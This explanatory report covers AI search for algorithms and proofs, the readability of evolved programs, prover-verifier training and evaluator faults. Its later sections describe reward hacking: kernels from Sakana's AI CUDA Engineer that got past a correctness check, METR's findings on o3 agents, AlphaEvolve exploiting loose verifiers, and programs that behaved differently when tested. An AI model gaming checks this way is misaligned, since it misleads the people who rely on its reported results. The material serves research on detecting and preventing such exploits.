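Hypercubes are common among small intervals and rare among large ones. For n = 7, about 93% of the intervals three steps high are hypercubes, but only 64 of the 313,063 intervals nine steps high are, and none of the taller ones are. A mathematician might guess from such examples that the dimension of the largest hypercube grows only in proportion to n. The best general construction, from a thesis by Nathan Reading, produced hypercubes whose dimension did grow in proportion to n and was 22 for n = 16.

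The team searched for hypercubes indirectly, by looking for pairs of permutations with a large "d-invariant". A computer can calculate this number quickly, and it equals the dimension when the interval is a hypercube. The team had already found pairs by hand with a d-invariant of 2n − 4 for even n and 2n − 5 for odd n, and wanted to know whether any pairs had a larger one.

The researchers tried FunSearch first, at a total cost of about $10. Within half an hour it found short programs that nearly matched their own construction. One of these programs returned three permutations instead of two, but the evaluator ignored the third. After the researchers changed one number in this program, it gave 2n − 5 for every n.

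The team used AlphaEvolve to search for programs, scoring each by its average d-invariant for n from 10 to 50. The prompt included the known values and instructions to find a general construction. After several hours the programs were beating 2n − 5 for most n, but their results still seemed to grow at about the same rate. The team left the search running overnight. By the end it had evaluated 3,000 to 5,000 programs, using about $70 worth of language-model output, and the best program's results were growing faster than any fixed multiple of n.

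Nobody knew why the program worked, so the team had to "decompile" it into something with human meaning, which took several days, according to Williamson (2026) in *AI and humanity's long conversation*. The program was long, and much of it had no effect. It contained a random-search routine that the team believes almost never ran. Another part searched through a large class of recursive constructions but always chose the same one.

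The numbers gave them a clue. Doubling n seemed to double the d-invariant and then add n:

```
d(2n) = 2 × d(n) + n

n = 1:    0
n = 2:    2 × 0  + 1 = 1
n = 4:    2 × 1  + 2 = 4
n = 8:    2 × 4  + 4 = 12
n = 16:   2 × 12 + 8 = 32
```

When n was a power of two, the essential part of the program reversed the binary digits of each position. For n = 8, position 1 is 001 in binary, which reverses to 100, or 4. Doing this for positions 0 to 7 gives the permutation 0, 4, 2, 6, 1, 5, 3, 7. The other permutation of the pair is the same list backwards. The team had already found this pair for n = 8 without noticing the pattern, which improves on their own construction only when n is larger than 8.

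| n | Reading's hypercube | d-invariant of the team's own pairs | Bit reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10 | 12 | 12 |
| 16 | 22 | 28 | 32 |
| 32 | 46 | 60 | 80 |
| 1,024 | 1,534 | 2,044 | 5,120 |

The team expected it to be difficult to prove that the intervals were hypercubes, because even counting the permutations in an interval is usually hard. But they found a simple description of the permutations in these intervals. Suppose n = 2^m, and the positions are divided into blocks of size a and the values into blocks of size b, where a and b are powers of two and ab = n. A permutation belongs to the interval if, for every such division, its entries are spread evenly, with exactly one in each combination of a position block and a value block.

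By the theorem, these permutations form an interval that is a hypercube of dimension m × 2^(m−1). As in the small case, this is because there are m × 2^(m−1) places where two entries can be arranged in either of two ways, and these choices are independent. In general, the new hypercubes have at least half the largest possible dimension. For n = 16, the dimension can't exceed 44, because a hypercube of dimension d needs 2^d different permutations and 16 numbers have only about 2^44.

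Earlier programs in the same run had used bit reversal, but they did badly when n was not a power of two, and the final program did not descend from them. The team points out that a slightly different score would have favored these early programs. The largest possible d-invariant never falls as n grows, so the evaluator could have credited a program at each n with its best result up to that size. AlphaEvolve still found bit reversal again, in a program that also did reasonably well at values of n that are not powers of two.

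The evenly spread permutations were also already known. Specialists in numerical integration used them to choose well-spaced sample points. The researchers searched AlphaEvolve's logs and found mentions of bit reversal, but no reference to the work on numerical integration.

### Algorithms from reasoning agents

In autumn 2026, language models also found important algorithms by reasoning about a problem and proving their results, rather than by running an evolutionary search over scored programs. Two of these results overturned long-held beliefs about how fast a computer can solve a problem.

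The first concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each of the form "A or B or not C". Trying every assignment takes 2^n steps, and the best earlier algorithms took roughly 1.31^n. According to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, every algorithm for the problem needs at least c^n steps for some fixed c greater than 1. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis with an algorithm whose running time eventually falls below c^n for every such c. Anthropic also posted a refutation, and reported that an internal Claude model had found the core of Anthropic's algorithm with no human input.

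In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026), Lance Fortnow reports that OpenAI's result came with a machine-checked proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. By contrast, Thompson and Layzell needed years to explain most of one small circuit. A 3-SAT algorithm is easier to study than that circuit because its proof contains a reason for every step, even if the reasons are hard to read. Researchers who know the result is correct can also look for a simpler argument without worrying that they are trying to prove something false.

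The other result concerns the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal of n samples into its frequencies. The standard fast method takes about n log n operations, which many people thought was the best possible. Andreas Maier (December 2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims...*, describes OpenAI's proof that about n√(log n) are enough. The proof applies to linear circuits, in which each operation multiplies two earlier values by constants and adds the results. For about a million samples, log n is 20 and √(log n) is about 4.5. Both formulas leave out constant factors, so they don't show how large n must be before the new circuits are smaller.

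OpenAI also proved that no linear circuit can improve on this by more than a constant factor. AlphaEvolve could not have proved this by itself, because it only searches for good constructions. Maier wrote less than two weeks after OpenAI published the result, which is too soon to judge how well people will come to understand the circuits.

### Proofs that mathematicians struggle to follow

Williamson describes a "gradual decoupling of proof and understanding" over the past 50 years. Mathematicians had long used proof as a stand-in for understanding, since they seldom had one without the other. In 1976 a computer checked the many cases needed to show that four colours are enough for any map. In 2016 another computer proof, about colouring the whole numbers, took up 200 terabytes. Williamson expects increasingly powerful AI systems to produce many more proofs without understanding, and thinks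 mathematicians will have to change what they reward.

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof of September 2026 shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians accept the 166-page proof as correct but say they have learned little from it. James Maynard of Oxford said it was "very difficult to really extract any human understanding" from the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano, who worked on the study of AlphaEvolve's 67 problems, said the paper was "not written for humans".

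The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers, was even less readable. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it with Claude and released it on 20 November 2026 without an explanatory paper. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that it consisted of 175,187 files containing about 17 million lines in the proof language Lean. The maintainers of Lean and its library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Torres (2026) relays the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's view that distilling the proof's ideas will take years.

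Partial explanations appeared almost at once. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into 14 components and summarizes it in three steps. The hypothesis says that certain points, the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function, all lie on one line. The first step uses number theory to give an upper limit on certain sums over the primes. The second shows that a zero to the right of the line would break this limit, and the third uses a symmetry to rule out zeros to the left. Most of the difficulty is in the first step. By 22 November Rubinstein had written a 265-page guide with the help of AI systems, but its account of that step depended on 13 statements that it did not prove.

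Much of the proof's length was also avoidable. Alpöge wrote on social media, "I bet most is unnecessary in the end", as Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Deleting unused code could remove only about 8% of the proof, according to Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*. But on 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, released a complete rewrite of about 76,000 lines, along with a more readable edition of about 300,000 lines. When Landymore's article came out three days later, mathematicians had a map of the argument and a documented version of the code, but no complete explanation of the proof's hardest step.

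## Why are search results hard to read, and what makes them readable?

Search results can be hard to read for several reasons, and fixing one can make another worse. The AlphaEvolve program behind the large Bruhat hypercubes was hard to read partly because it was long and much of its code had no effect. Thompson's circuit was hard to read even though it used only 32 cells.

### Parts that affect one another freely

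People can't design a large circuit by thinking about everything in it at once. Thompson wrote that designing the tone discriminator on paper would have required equations for the electrical interactions between every piece of metal and silicon, at every stage of the work. Engineers avoid this by dividing a system into parts they can understand separately and restricting how those parts affect one another. A clock, for example, lets signals pass between parts only at set moments. Engineers then do the same inside each part.

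The search could work without these restrictions. It changed a few bits at a time and measured the whole circuit, so keeping the parts separate had no benefit. Thompson's encoding of circuits as bit strings didn't favour separate parts either, and he was not surprised that the wiring showed none. If he is right, human designs are readable partly because their designers had to understand them while making them.

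Separate parts can still appear in a search result, even though nothing in the search favors them. Thompson and Layzell eventually identified three sections of the circuit with different roles.

Short machine code is hard to read because it often relies on side effects of instructions, such as setting the carry flag, that programmers usually ignore. An exhaustive search for the shortest program will use any side effect that saves an instruction. In Massalin's signum program, the carry flag first shows whether x is negative and later whether it is nonzero, so a reader can't understand the instructions one at a time.

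### Code that does nothing

Evolved programs are often hard to read because much of their code has no effect. Researchers call it "bloat" when programs keep growing without a matching improvement in their scores.

*Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations* (2017) describes an extreme case of program growth. The task was to build a circuit that uses two of its six inputs to choose which of the other four to copy to the output. Each candidate was a tree of logic gates, and the evaluator tested it on all 64 possible input combinations. A tree with 27 nodes (gates and inputs) is enough, but some trees grew to more than 100 million nodes in runs of up to 100,000 generations with a population of 500.

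One theory is that inert code protects useful code. Random changes usually damage useful code but are harmless in inert code, so a program with a lot of inert code is more likely to have offspring that work as well as it does. *An evolutionary model with Turing machines* (2007) describes two other theories. In "hitchhiking", inert code spreads because it happens to be next to useful code when the search copies a section from one program to another. In "removal bias", long insertions survive more often than long deletions, because an insertion into an inert stretch can be any length, while a deletion longer than the stretch cuts into useful code.

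A fourth explanation, which gives inert code no special role, is that a good program has far more long versions than short ones. A program can always be made longer without changing what it does, but it can be shortened only so far. A search that wanders among equally good versions will therefore tend to drift towards the long ones.

Selection seems to be necessary for bloat. According to *On The Nature Of The Phenotype In Tree Genetic Programming* (2024), Walter Tackett found in 1994 that programs grew in proportion to the strength of selection, and that bloat didn't occur when the search chose programs without using their scores. This counts against the idea that random changes alone make programs longer, but it doesn't show which of the theories is right.

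*The Struggle for Existence* (2023) tested the protection theory by changing how mutations worked. In one version, each program could receive only one mutation. Suppose ten of a program's instructions matter. With no inert code, the mutation always hits one of those ten, but with 90 inert instructions added, it has only a 10% chance of doing so. Longer programs did better in this version, even though they ran the same code as shorter ones.

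In the other version, every instruction had its own chance of mutating. If that chance is 1%, all ten useful instructions remain unmutated about 90% of the time, however much inert code surrounds them. Longer programs had no advantage, as the theory predicts. This is good evidence that protection can cause bloat, though bloat may also have other causes in other searches.

*Avoiding the Bloat with Stochastic Grammar-based Genetic Programming* notes that earlier researchers got significantly worse results when they deleted inert code in every generation of the search. Deleting it after the search avoids this problem, since the program no longer has to survive mutations. A size limit is another common remedy, according to *A Survey on Techniques of Improving Generalization Ability of Genetic Programming Solutions* (2012).

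Thompson suggested that protection against mutations might explain why so few cells in his circuit contributed to its behavior. The circuit's description was always 1,800 bits long, so it couldn't grow. It could become less vulnerable to mutations only if fewer of those bits mattered.

Programs written by language models also accumulate useless code, as the Bruhat program did. The theories about random mutation apply less directly here, because a model chooses its edits. A simpler explanation is that when programs are scored only on their results, removing harmless code doesn't improve the score.

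### More programs than anyone can read

Even when each program is readable, there may be too many to read. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* reports that one AlphaEvolve run can last several days and produce tens of thousands of programs, often thousands of lines long. In the study, 11 mathematicians set up more than 2,300 such searches in three months.

The mathematicians mostly judged progress by how the score was changing, the mathematical objects the programs had built, and pictures of those objects, rather than by reading the code. The interface encouraged this by prompting a language model to write drawing code for each new problem. These methods helped them decide whether to continue a search, but not always to understand its results. One mathematician couldn't tell whether a result was "just a lucky configuration or an interesting new strategy". Sometimes they let a search continue after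 it had found a good answer, to see whether a simpler one would appear.

### Why some results are easy to read

Searching among programs can also favour simple, structured answers, because it tends to avoid objects with no short description. Georgiev and colleagues add that many natural programs may produce the same elegant object, which gives the search more ways to find it. The result could even be easier to understand than one a person built case by case.

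Bit reversal, for example, can be stated in one sentence, but it was hidden in a long program. The argument applies to the idea behind a program, and the code can still be messy.

Georgiev and colleagues also found that giving AlphaEvolve less information could help. When they wanted readable programs that worked for many problem sizes, they showed it the best known answers only for small sizes. They think this encouraged more fundamental ideas. This is their judgement as experienced users, since they didn't measure how readable the programs were.

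The argument is weaker for problems whose best answer has no short description. It also doesn't apply to AlphaEvolve's search mode, where a program might only refine an object that earlier programs built.

### Including simplicity in the score

A more direct method is to make the evaluator reward simplicity. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to write programs that predict a player's next move in rock-paper-scissors. Their data came from 300-round games that 411 people and several language models played against simple bots. They wanted to compare the players' strategies, so an accurate but unreadable program would have been of little use.

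The evaluator scored each program on its predictions and on its "Halstead effort", an estimate of how hard code is to understand. The usual formula for Halstead effort is:

```
effort = (distinct operators / 2)
         × (total operands / distinct operands)
         × total symbols × log2(distinct symbols)
```

Operators are symbols such as + and =, operands are variables and numbers, and "symbols" counts both.

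For each kind of player, Wang and colleagues took the programs that no other program beat on both prediction and simplicity. From these they chose the simplest one whose prediction score was within 0.005 of the best, where random guessing scores about 0.333. Many programs predicted almost equally well but differed in complexity, so choosing a simple one reduced accuracy only slightly.

The chosen programs were simple enough to compare. All of them learned which moves had worked and kept a record of the opponent's habits. The program for human players counted how often the opponent had made each move. The program for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro counted how often each move followed each other move, which can reveal more patterns. Wang and colleagues think this difference explains why Gemini won more often than people did, but they treat the programs as hypotheses about how the players think.

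Halstead effort is only a rough guide to readability. Here are two ways to clear the lowest 1 in a nonzero number x:

```
x = x AND (x − 1)          effort: about 49

m = 1                      effort: about 434
while (x AND m) == 0:
    m = 2 × m
x = x − m
```

The formula rates the loop as almost nine times as hard, although most programmers would understand it sooner. Penalizing length or symbols discourages bloat, but too strong a penalty can encourage the dense tricks that make superoptimized code hard to read.

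### Training a model to write checkable answers

Another approach is to train the language model itself to produce answers that are easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried this with written solutions to grade-school math problems. They first trained a model only to reach the right final answer. Its solutions grew longer, often solving the same problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible, though the answers were still correct.

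In OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people had 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct. They made nearly twice as many errors on solutions from a more heavily trained model as on solutions from a less heavily trained one.

To prevent this, the researchers trained two models against each other. The "prover" writes solutions, and the "verifier", a model trained with about a thousandth as much computing power, judges them. Each round has two stages:

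1. The verifier learns to distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones, using examples from earlier rounds.
2. The prover practises two roles. In its "helpful" role, it earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing. In its "sneaky" role, it earns a reward for incorrect solutions that the verifier finds convincing.

An error that the verifier misses in one round becomes a training example in the next, so the sneaky prover has to find new errors. Ideally, the verifier would eventually accept every correct solution from the helpful prover and reject every incorrect solution that any similar prover could write, though real models only approximate this.

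By the end of training, people could judge the helpful prover's solutions as accurately as the original model's. But the prover's accuracy improved only about half as much as that of a model trained only for correct answers, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the helpful prover's accuracy at 60% and the other model's at 80%.

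When the verifier was about as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard for people to judge. Training with a verifier ten thousand times smaller was unstable and produced weak, hard-to-read solutions. Kirchner and colleagues say poorly chosen training settings could be part of the cause.

In these studies, an answer is "legible" if it is easy to check, which doesn't mean a reader can understand why it works. The experiments used short mathematics problems with known answers, so they don't show whether the method would work on long programs.

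The loss of accuracy may be avoidable. Kirchner and colleagues suggested using one model to solve the problem and another to rewrite the solution. Kim and Lee tested a version of this: they trained a solver for accuracy, then trained a "translator" to turn its solutions into a checkable form without changing the answers.

| Model | Accuracy on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
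| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |
| Solver trained only for accuracy | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |

The translator preserved almost all of the solver's accuracy. The ordinary game did much worse here than in OpenAI's experiment. Kim and Lee think this may be partly because their prover couldn't work through the problem before writing its solution. They used small models and didn't test the translations on people, though they noticed the solutions became shorter and better organized.

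*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) considers a checker who makes mistakes and asks whether a guarantee covers every strategy a prover might use or only the average case. The distinction also matters for OpenAI's results, because a low average error rate among human checkers wouldn't show how often a model trying to deceive them could succeed.

### Steering a search while it runs

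An expert can follow a search and influence it while it runs. Liang and colleagues built EvoMaestro for this. It displays the programs as a family tree and groups those with similar ideas, even if their code looks different. An expert can suggest a change in ordinary language, merge two programs, or stop the search from building on a particular one. A chat assistant explains selected programs and adds notes to individual lines.

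In a test, 12 engineers and graduate students each used EvoMaestro for one problem and ShinkaEvolve's existing interface for another. They spent 15 minutes investigating each search and 10 minutes deciding how to change it.

| Average rating or score | EvoMaestro | Existing interface |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the search (out of 7) | 6.20 | 4.65 |
| Ease and usefulness (out of 7) | 6.31 | 4.61 |
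| Mental workload (median, lower is better) | 3.08 | 4.25 |

Participants felt they understood the search better, but these figures don't measure whether their understanding was correct. Three participants had also taken part in the interviews that shaped the design. The study didn't compare the quality of the programs the two tools produced.

A longer demonstration shows how understanding can improve a search. One of the study's co-authors spent about 16 hours over seven days on a problem about routing traffic between computers. He noticed that the best program never used more than 20 of its allowed 50 seconds. He told the system to make the program keep searching until just before the limit, and the score rose from about 44,000 to 44,500. After he merged in a method from another program, it reached 45,000, and the best of more than 200 programs eventually scored 45,800. He wrote no code.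 But nobody ran the same search without him, so it is unclear how much his guidance contributed to the improvement.

### Explaining a finished program

Thompson and Layzell's methods for studying a circuit also work on programs. The simplest is to remove a piece of code and run the evaluator again. If the score doesn't change, the piece may be unnecessary, but it may also handle a rare case that the tests missed, or another piece may do its job once it is removed. Removals that each seem harmless can also add up to a noticeable loss, as Thompson found with some cells in his circuit.

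A program's ancestry can show where an important idea first appeared. The reader finds where the score jumped and compares the programs just before and after. By default, EvoMaestro highlights programs that score at least 15% better than their parents. If an edit made several changes, the reader has to test them separately to see which one mattered. The clearest version of an idea may also be outside the direct line of ancestors, as bit reversal was in the Bruhat search.

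Sometimes a reader can replace the program with a formula. The formula for AlphaEvolve's three-dimensional Kakeya sets gives an exact size for every prime it covers, such as 697 points for p = 13. If the program produced a set of 698 points for p = 13, the formula would be wrong.

The easiest way to understand a search result is to ask a language model to explain it. EvoMaestro's chat assistant received the highest average rating of any feature, 6.42 out of 7. AlphaEvolve's interface also offered short model-written summaries, which its designers describe as vague but useful for deciding which programs to examine.

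*ResearchEVO* (Zhao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) automates both the search for an algorithm and the work of explaining it. It first searches for the best-scoring algorithm without considering whether anyone can explain it. A language model then looks for related research, designs and runs experiments, and writes a paper about the algorithm. Zhao and colleagues report that the papers from their two test problems contained no invented citations. Checking citations is useful, but a paper can cite real sources and still give the wrong reason for a result.

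Liang and colleagues warn that a model's explanations can be plausible but incorrect, especially when the reader isn't an expert. Neither they nor AlphaEvolve's interface designers measured how often this happens, so the high ratings show only that people liked the explanations.

A better test is to use the explanation to predict the effect of changing the program. In Massalin's signum program, the third instruction negates a number, but only to turn the carry on when x is positive. The carry is already on when x is negative. This explanation correctly predicts the effect of each change in the table.

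| Change to the program | x = 5 | x = 0 | x = −5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Delete the third instruction | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Erase the negated number but leave the carry alone | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Turn the carry off before the last instruction | 0 | 0 | −2 |

Deleting the third instruction makes the program's answer for 5 wrong. A reader might reasonably guess that the instruction handles negative numbers, and that explanation fits the unchanged program, but if it were right, the deletion would spoil the answer for −5 instead.

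The most useful changes are ones where competing explanations predict different results. Unusual inputs can also help test an explanation. For example, the input −2^31 exposes a small error in Massalin's own explanation. A reader can also test a language model's explanation by asking the model to predict the effects of several changes before running any of them.

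## When does passing the tests not mean the program is correct?

A program can pass a million random tests and still be wrong. Suppose it takes one 32-bit number and gives a wrong answer for exactly one of the 2^32 possible values. The chance that N random tests all miss that value is:

```
(1 − 1/2^32)^N

N = 1 million:    0.9998
N = 1 billion:    0.79
N = 3 billion:    0.50
```

Three billion random tests find the fault only half the time. Trying every value once takes 43% more tests and always finds it.

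Massalin's superoptimizer found a five-instruction program for absolute values that works for every signed 32-bit number except −2^31, which it leaves negative because the correct answer, 2^31, is too large to represent. Tests on the integers from −1024 to 1024, which Massalin used for signum, would miss this error. Ordinary code that negates negative numbers gives the same result, so the program is correct if the specification is the code it replaces, but not if it is the mathematical definition of absolute value.

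Searching makes false passes more likely. Suppose a set of tests passes one in every 100,000 wrong programs. A person who writes a single program can be fairly confident in it if it passes. But if a search tries a million wrong programs and one correct one, about eleven will pass, and ten of those will be wrong. Picking the fastest of the eleven may be worse than choosing at random, because a program can often save time by leaving out part of the job.

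### Why Massalin never found an incorrect program

Massalin's superoptimizer tested 50,000 candidates a second and stopped at the first one that passed its tests. If one wrong candidate in 100,000 had passed, a typical search would have stopped at a wrong program after about two seconds. The longest searches ran for several hours and tested hundreds of millions of candidates, yet Massalin never found an incorrect program in the results. The real rate of false passes must have been thousands of times lower than one in 100,000.

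Massalin's tests probably caught wrong programs mainly because the programs were short. A dozen arithmetic instructions without jumps leave little room for special cases, so a wrong program is usually wrong for many inputs and fails almost at once. His hand-picked test values also helped.

Even short wrong programs sometimes pass, as Bansal and Aiken found with code that tests whether two values are equal. Language models can write much longer programs, with a separate branch for each case, so Massalin's experience is a poor guide to the programs they write. The calculation also assumes wrong programs pass by luck, but an evaluator exploit, which scores well through a fault in the evaluator, can pass every time. An evolutionary search will then build new candidates from it.

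### Exploits in evolutionary searches

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes many evaluator exploits. Its 32 stories were chosen from 90 submissions partly because they were surprising, so they can't show how common exploits are. But the researchers who compiled them think the most common surprise in their field is probably discovering that they had rewarded something they didn't intend.

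| Task | What the evaluator checked | What scored well |
|---|---|---|
| Repair a sorting program | whether the output was in order | a program that always returned an empty list |
| Produce the right output | how far the output was from answers stored in files | a program that deleted the files |
| Repair a program within a limit on processor time | processor time used | programs that slept forever |
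| Learn which objects are poisonous | whether the choices were right | networks that ignored the objects and alternated between eating and not eating |
| Stop an aircraft landing on a ship | simulated forces on the aircraft | a force so large that the simulator recorded it as zero |
| Win at five-in-a-row on an unlimited board | games won | a move so far away that opposing programs ran out of memory |

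The first three cases come from GenProg, which repairs faulty software by evolving it and scores each candidate by the number of tests it passes. The sorting test checked that the output was in order but not that it contained the same numbers as the input, which sorting also requires. People who write tests for other programmers can easily leave out the second check, since no programmer would submit a sorting program that returns nothing.

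The evaluator treated a missing file as a perfect match, so when one program deleted the answer files, it and the other candidates got perfect scores. Reading the other candidates' code would not have explained their scores.

The poison experiment failed because the researchers always alternated food and poison. A network could choose correctly every time by reversing its last choice, without any information about the object. Randomizing the order solved the problem.

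### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced a system that used language models to write faster GPU kernels. A kernel is a small program that runs on a GPU, the kind of chip that runs most AI models. In *The AI CUDA Engineer*, Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025) tested the system on KernelBench, a set of 250 neural-network tasks written in PyTorch, a widely used AI programming library. The system first translated each task into a working kernel, then used an evolutionary search to make it faster. A kernel counted as correct if its output matched PyTorch's closely enough.

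The researchers reported kernels at least as fast as PyTorch's own code for 186 of the 250 tasks. The median speed-up for those 186 was 1.52×, and some kernels appeared to be at least 50 times as fast. They also released more than 17,000 kernels that they described as verified.

Outside checks showed that the largest speed-ups were not valid. Import AI (2025), a newsletter, reports that a Twitter user examined some of the kernels and found that they were getting around the evaluation. Four days after the date on the paper, *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) carried a statement in which the company admitted that some kernels had skipped the correctness check by exploiting a memory fault in the evaluator. Sakana's chief executive, David Ha, then said that preliminary results put the true improvement "closer to the 10% to 100% level" (a speed-up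 of 1.1× to 2×), according to a Nikkei Asia headline reposted by Techmeme.

The median of 1.52× falls within that range. A few false results can produce a spectacular maximum, but they hardly move a median.

### Flaws in the benchmark

Some of the tasks were also faulty. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, found problems in about 40 of KernelBench's 250 tasks, or 16%. Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, describe several kinds of flaw:

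- The PyTorch code was inefficient, so it was easy to beat.
- The correct outputs were so small that rounding errors could swamp them.
- The outputs hardly changed when the random inputs changed.

The second flaw matters because evaluators have to tolerate small differences. GPUs round their results, and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. If the evaluator accepts differences of up to 0.00001 and every correct output is smaller than that, a kernel that returns only zeros will pass.

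In this second paper, Sakana ran a newer version of its system on 200 KernelBench tasks and measured an average speed-up of 3.13×. The average fell to 1.49× without the flawed tasks, where some false speed-ups had reached 50× to 120×. This drop doesn't show what share of the fast kernels was invalid, because a single false speed-up of 100× among 200 tasks raises the average by about 0.5.

It is also not always clear which kernels should count as invalid. Superoptimizers are supposed to remove redundant operations, and a kernel that does so can be correct for every input, but Lange and colleagues count this as a form of cheating. The speed-up is real for that task, though it is weak evidence that the system can write good GPU code. Other kernels relied on particular input patterns or on assumptions about a network's weights, so they could give wrong answers with other inputs or weights.

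*Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) audited Sakana's kernels before using them in a comparison. By then, the public archive held about 30,000 kernels. For each of 59 problems, the researchers reviewed the code of the fastest kernel listed as correct, without running it. If it appeared to exploit the evaluation or used only PyTorch, they rejected it and reviewed the next fastest, continuing until they accepted one or had none left.

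Language models also exploit evaluators when they work as agents. METR found unusually high rates of this in its benchmark of AI research tasks, especially with OpenAI's o3 model. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* calls speeding up a script that fine-tunes a model the easiest task to exploit. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that the problem is particularly acute for agents because they can often run code or use the internet. An agent can explore the evaluation system directly, whereas GenProg found faults in its evaluation system through random changes.

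### Loose verifiers in mathematics

Georgiev and colleagues also encountered what they call a "cheating phenomenon" in their study of AlphaEvolve. Many of their problems required a condition to hold everywhere, such as a function never being negative. A computer can't check every point, so some of their evaluators checked only a sample.

A function can be positive at every point the evaluator checks and negative between them. For example, cos(200πx) is 1 at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on, but −1 halfway between those points. If making a function negative improves the score, the search is pushed toward functions that dip below zero between the checked points.

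The first problem the researchers tried went wrong in a similar way. They asked AlphaEvolve for a function that made a certain ratio of integrals, or areas under curves, as large as possible. Their evaluator estimated the integrals numerically. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and it always ended up with a highly irregular one for which the estimate was badly wrong. The scores were above 0.411, which mathematicians had already proved the ratio can never exceed.

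The researchers say that if they tried the problem again, they would allow only step functions with a fixed step width and a limited height. These are constant on each step, so a computer can integrate them exactly. This setup improved the previous bounds on several related problems.

In another experiment, the evaluator worked properly but tested too few cases. The task, from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, was to find the fewest rectangular tiles that can be placed on an n × n grid so that every row and column has exactly one uncovered square. An easy arrangement uses 2n − 2 tiles, but when n is a perfect square, the minimum is n + 2√n − 3. A 36 × 36 grid therefore needs 45 tiles instead of 70.

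Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for a program that worked for every n, but they scored the programs only on perfect squares. One resulting program was optimal for every perfect square but inconsistent for other sizes. The program did exactly what the score rewarded, so this wasn't an exploit. It even solved the original Olympiad problem, which concerned a 2025 × 2025 grid, because 2025 is 45². But only 45 of the numbers from 1 to 2025 are perfect squares, and good results on those sizes were little evidence that the program worked for the other 1,980.

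The researchers also report that some runs produced the correct arrangement directly, while others found a working solution by chance, without identifying the principle behind it. It was impossible to tell from the scores which had happened.

### How well the remedies work

One remedy is to keep some inputs out of the search and test the resulting programs on them afterwards. In the earlier example, ten wrong candidates passed a set of tests that rejects all but one wrong program in 100,000. If a second, independent set is equally strict, probably none of the ten will pass it. But more random inputs are unlikely to expose a program that fails on only one value in 2^32. Held-out inputs also become less useful if people keep using them to choose between programs, because the search then favors programs that pass on those inputs too.

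Lange and colleagues tested three of their optimized kernels on input sizes that the search hadn't used when measuring speed. The two kernels for simple operations lost some of their speed advantage on the new sizes, while the third, part of a larger image-recognition network, kept its advantage. KernelBench tests each task on only one input configuration, so it would not have shown this difference.

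Held-out inputs work less well when a program can behave differently under test. In an experiment described in the collection of evolutionary surprises, Charles Ofria wanted to stop a population of self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested every mutant in a separate environment and removed those that copied themselves faster than their parents. The test inputs were always the same, and the programs evolved to stop copying when they received them. Ofria then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as in the normal environment. This helped, but some programs evolved to sometimes skip the tasks that sped up copying, so they could pass the test by chance and copy faster later. He solved the problem by measuring copying rates in the normal environment and removing any program that copied faster than its ancestors.

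Inputs chosen to break a program can expose faults in far fewer tests than random ones. A single test at −2^31 catches the absolute-value fault that a million random tests would almost certainly miss. Good choices include the largest and smallest possible values, zero, equal inputs and overlapping memory addresses. People can choose these without understanding the program if they know where programs of that kind usually fail. An equivalence checker can find such inputs automatically, and the language model in Xu and colleagues' compiler experiment used them to correct some of its proposals.

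Exact arithmetic removes the rounding errors that a search can exploit, but it is slower. For one problem, Georgiev and colleagues wrote a fast evaluator that used rounded numbers and a slower, more reliable one that used exact fractions. Exact arithmetic can also narrow the problem. To check exactly whether a point lies on a line, they restricted the points to whole-number coordinates and the lines to rational slopes, which rules out some valid arrangements.

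It takes less computation to search with an approximate evaluator and then check the winner more strictly. Georgiev and colleagues did this when they looked for the largest sofa-like shape that can pass through a three-dimensional corridor with two turns. They estimated that AlphaEvolve's best shape had a volume of 1.84, and a rigorous calculation gave a guaranteed lower bound of 1.81. That bound is still higher than the estimated volume of the better of two earlier candidates, which was about 1.77.

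The check was also strict when AlphaEvolve arranged 593 equal spheres around a central one in 11 dimensions, one more than the previous record. The coordinates were rounded, so they couldn't be used to confirm directly that no spheres overlapped. But the calculated overlap was below about 10^−20, small enough to prove mathematically that an exact arrangement existed nearby.

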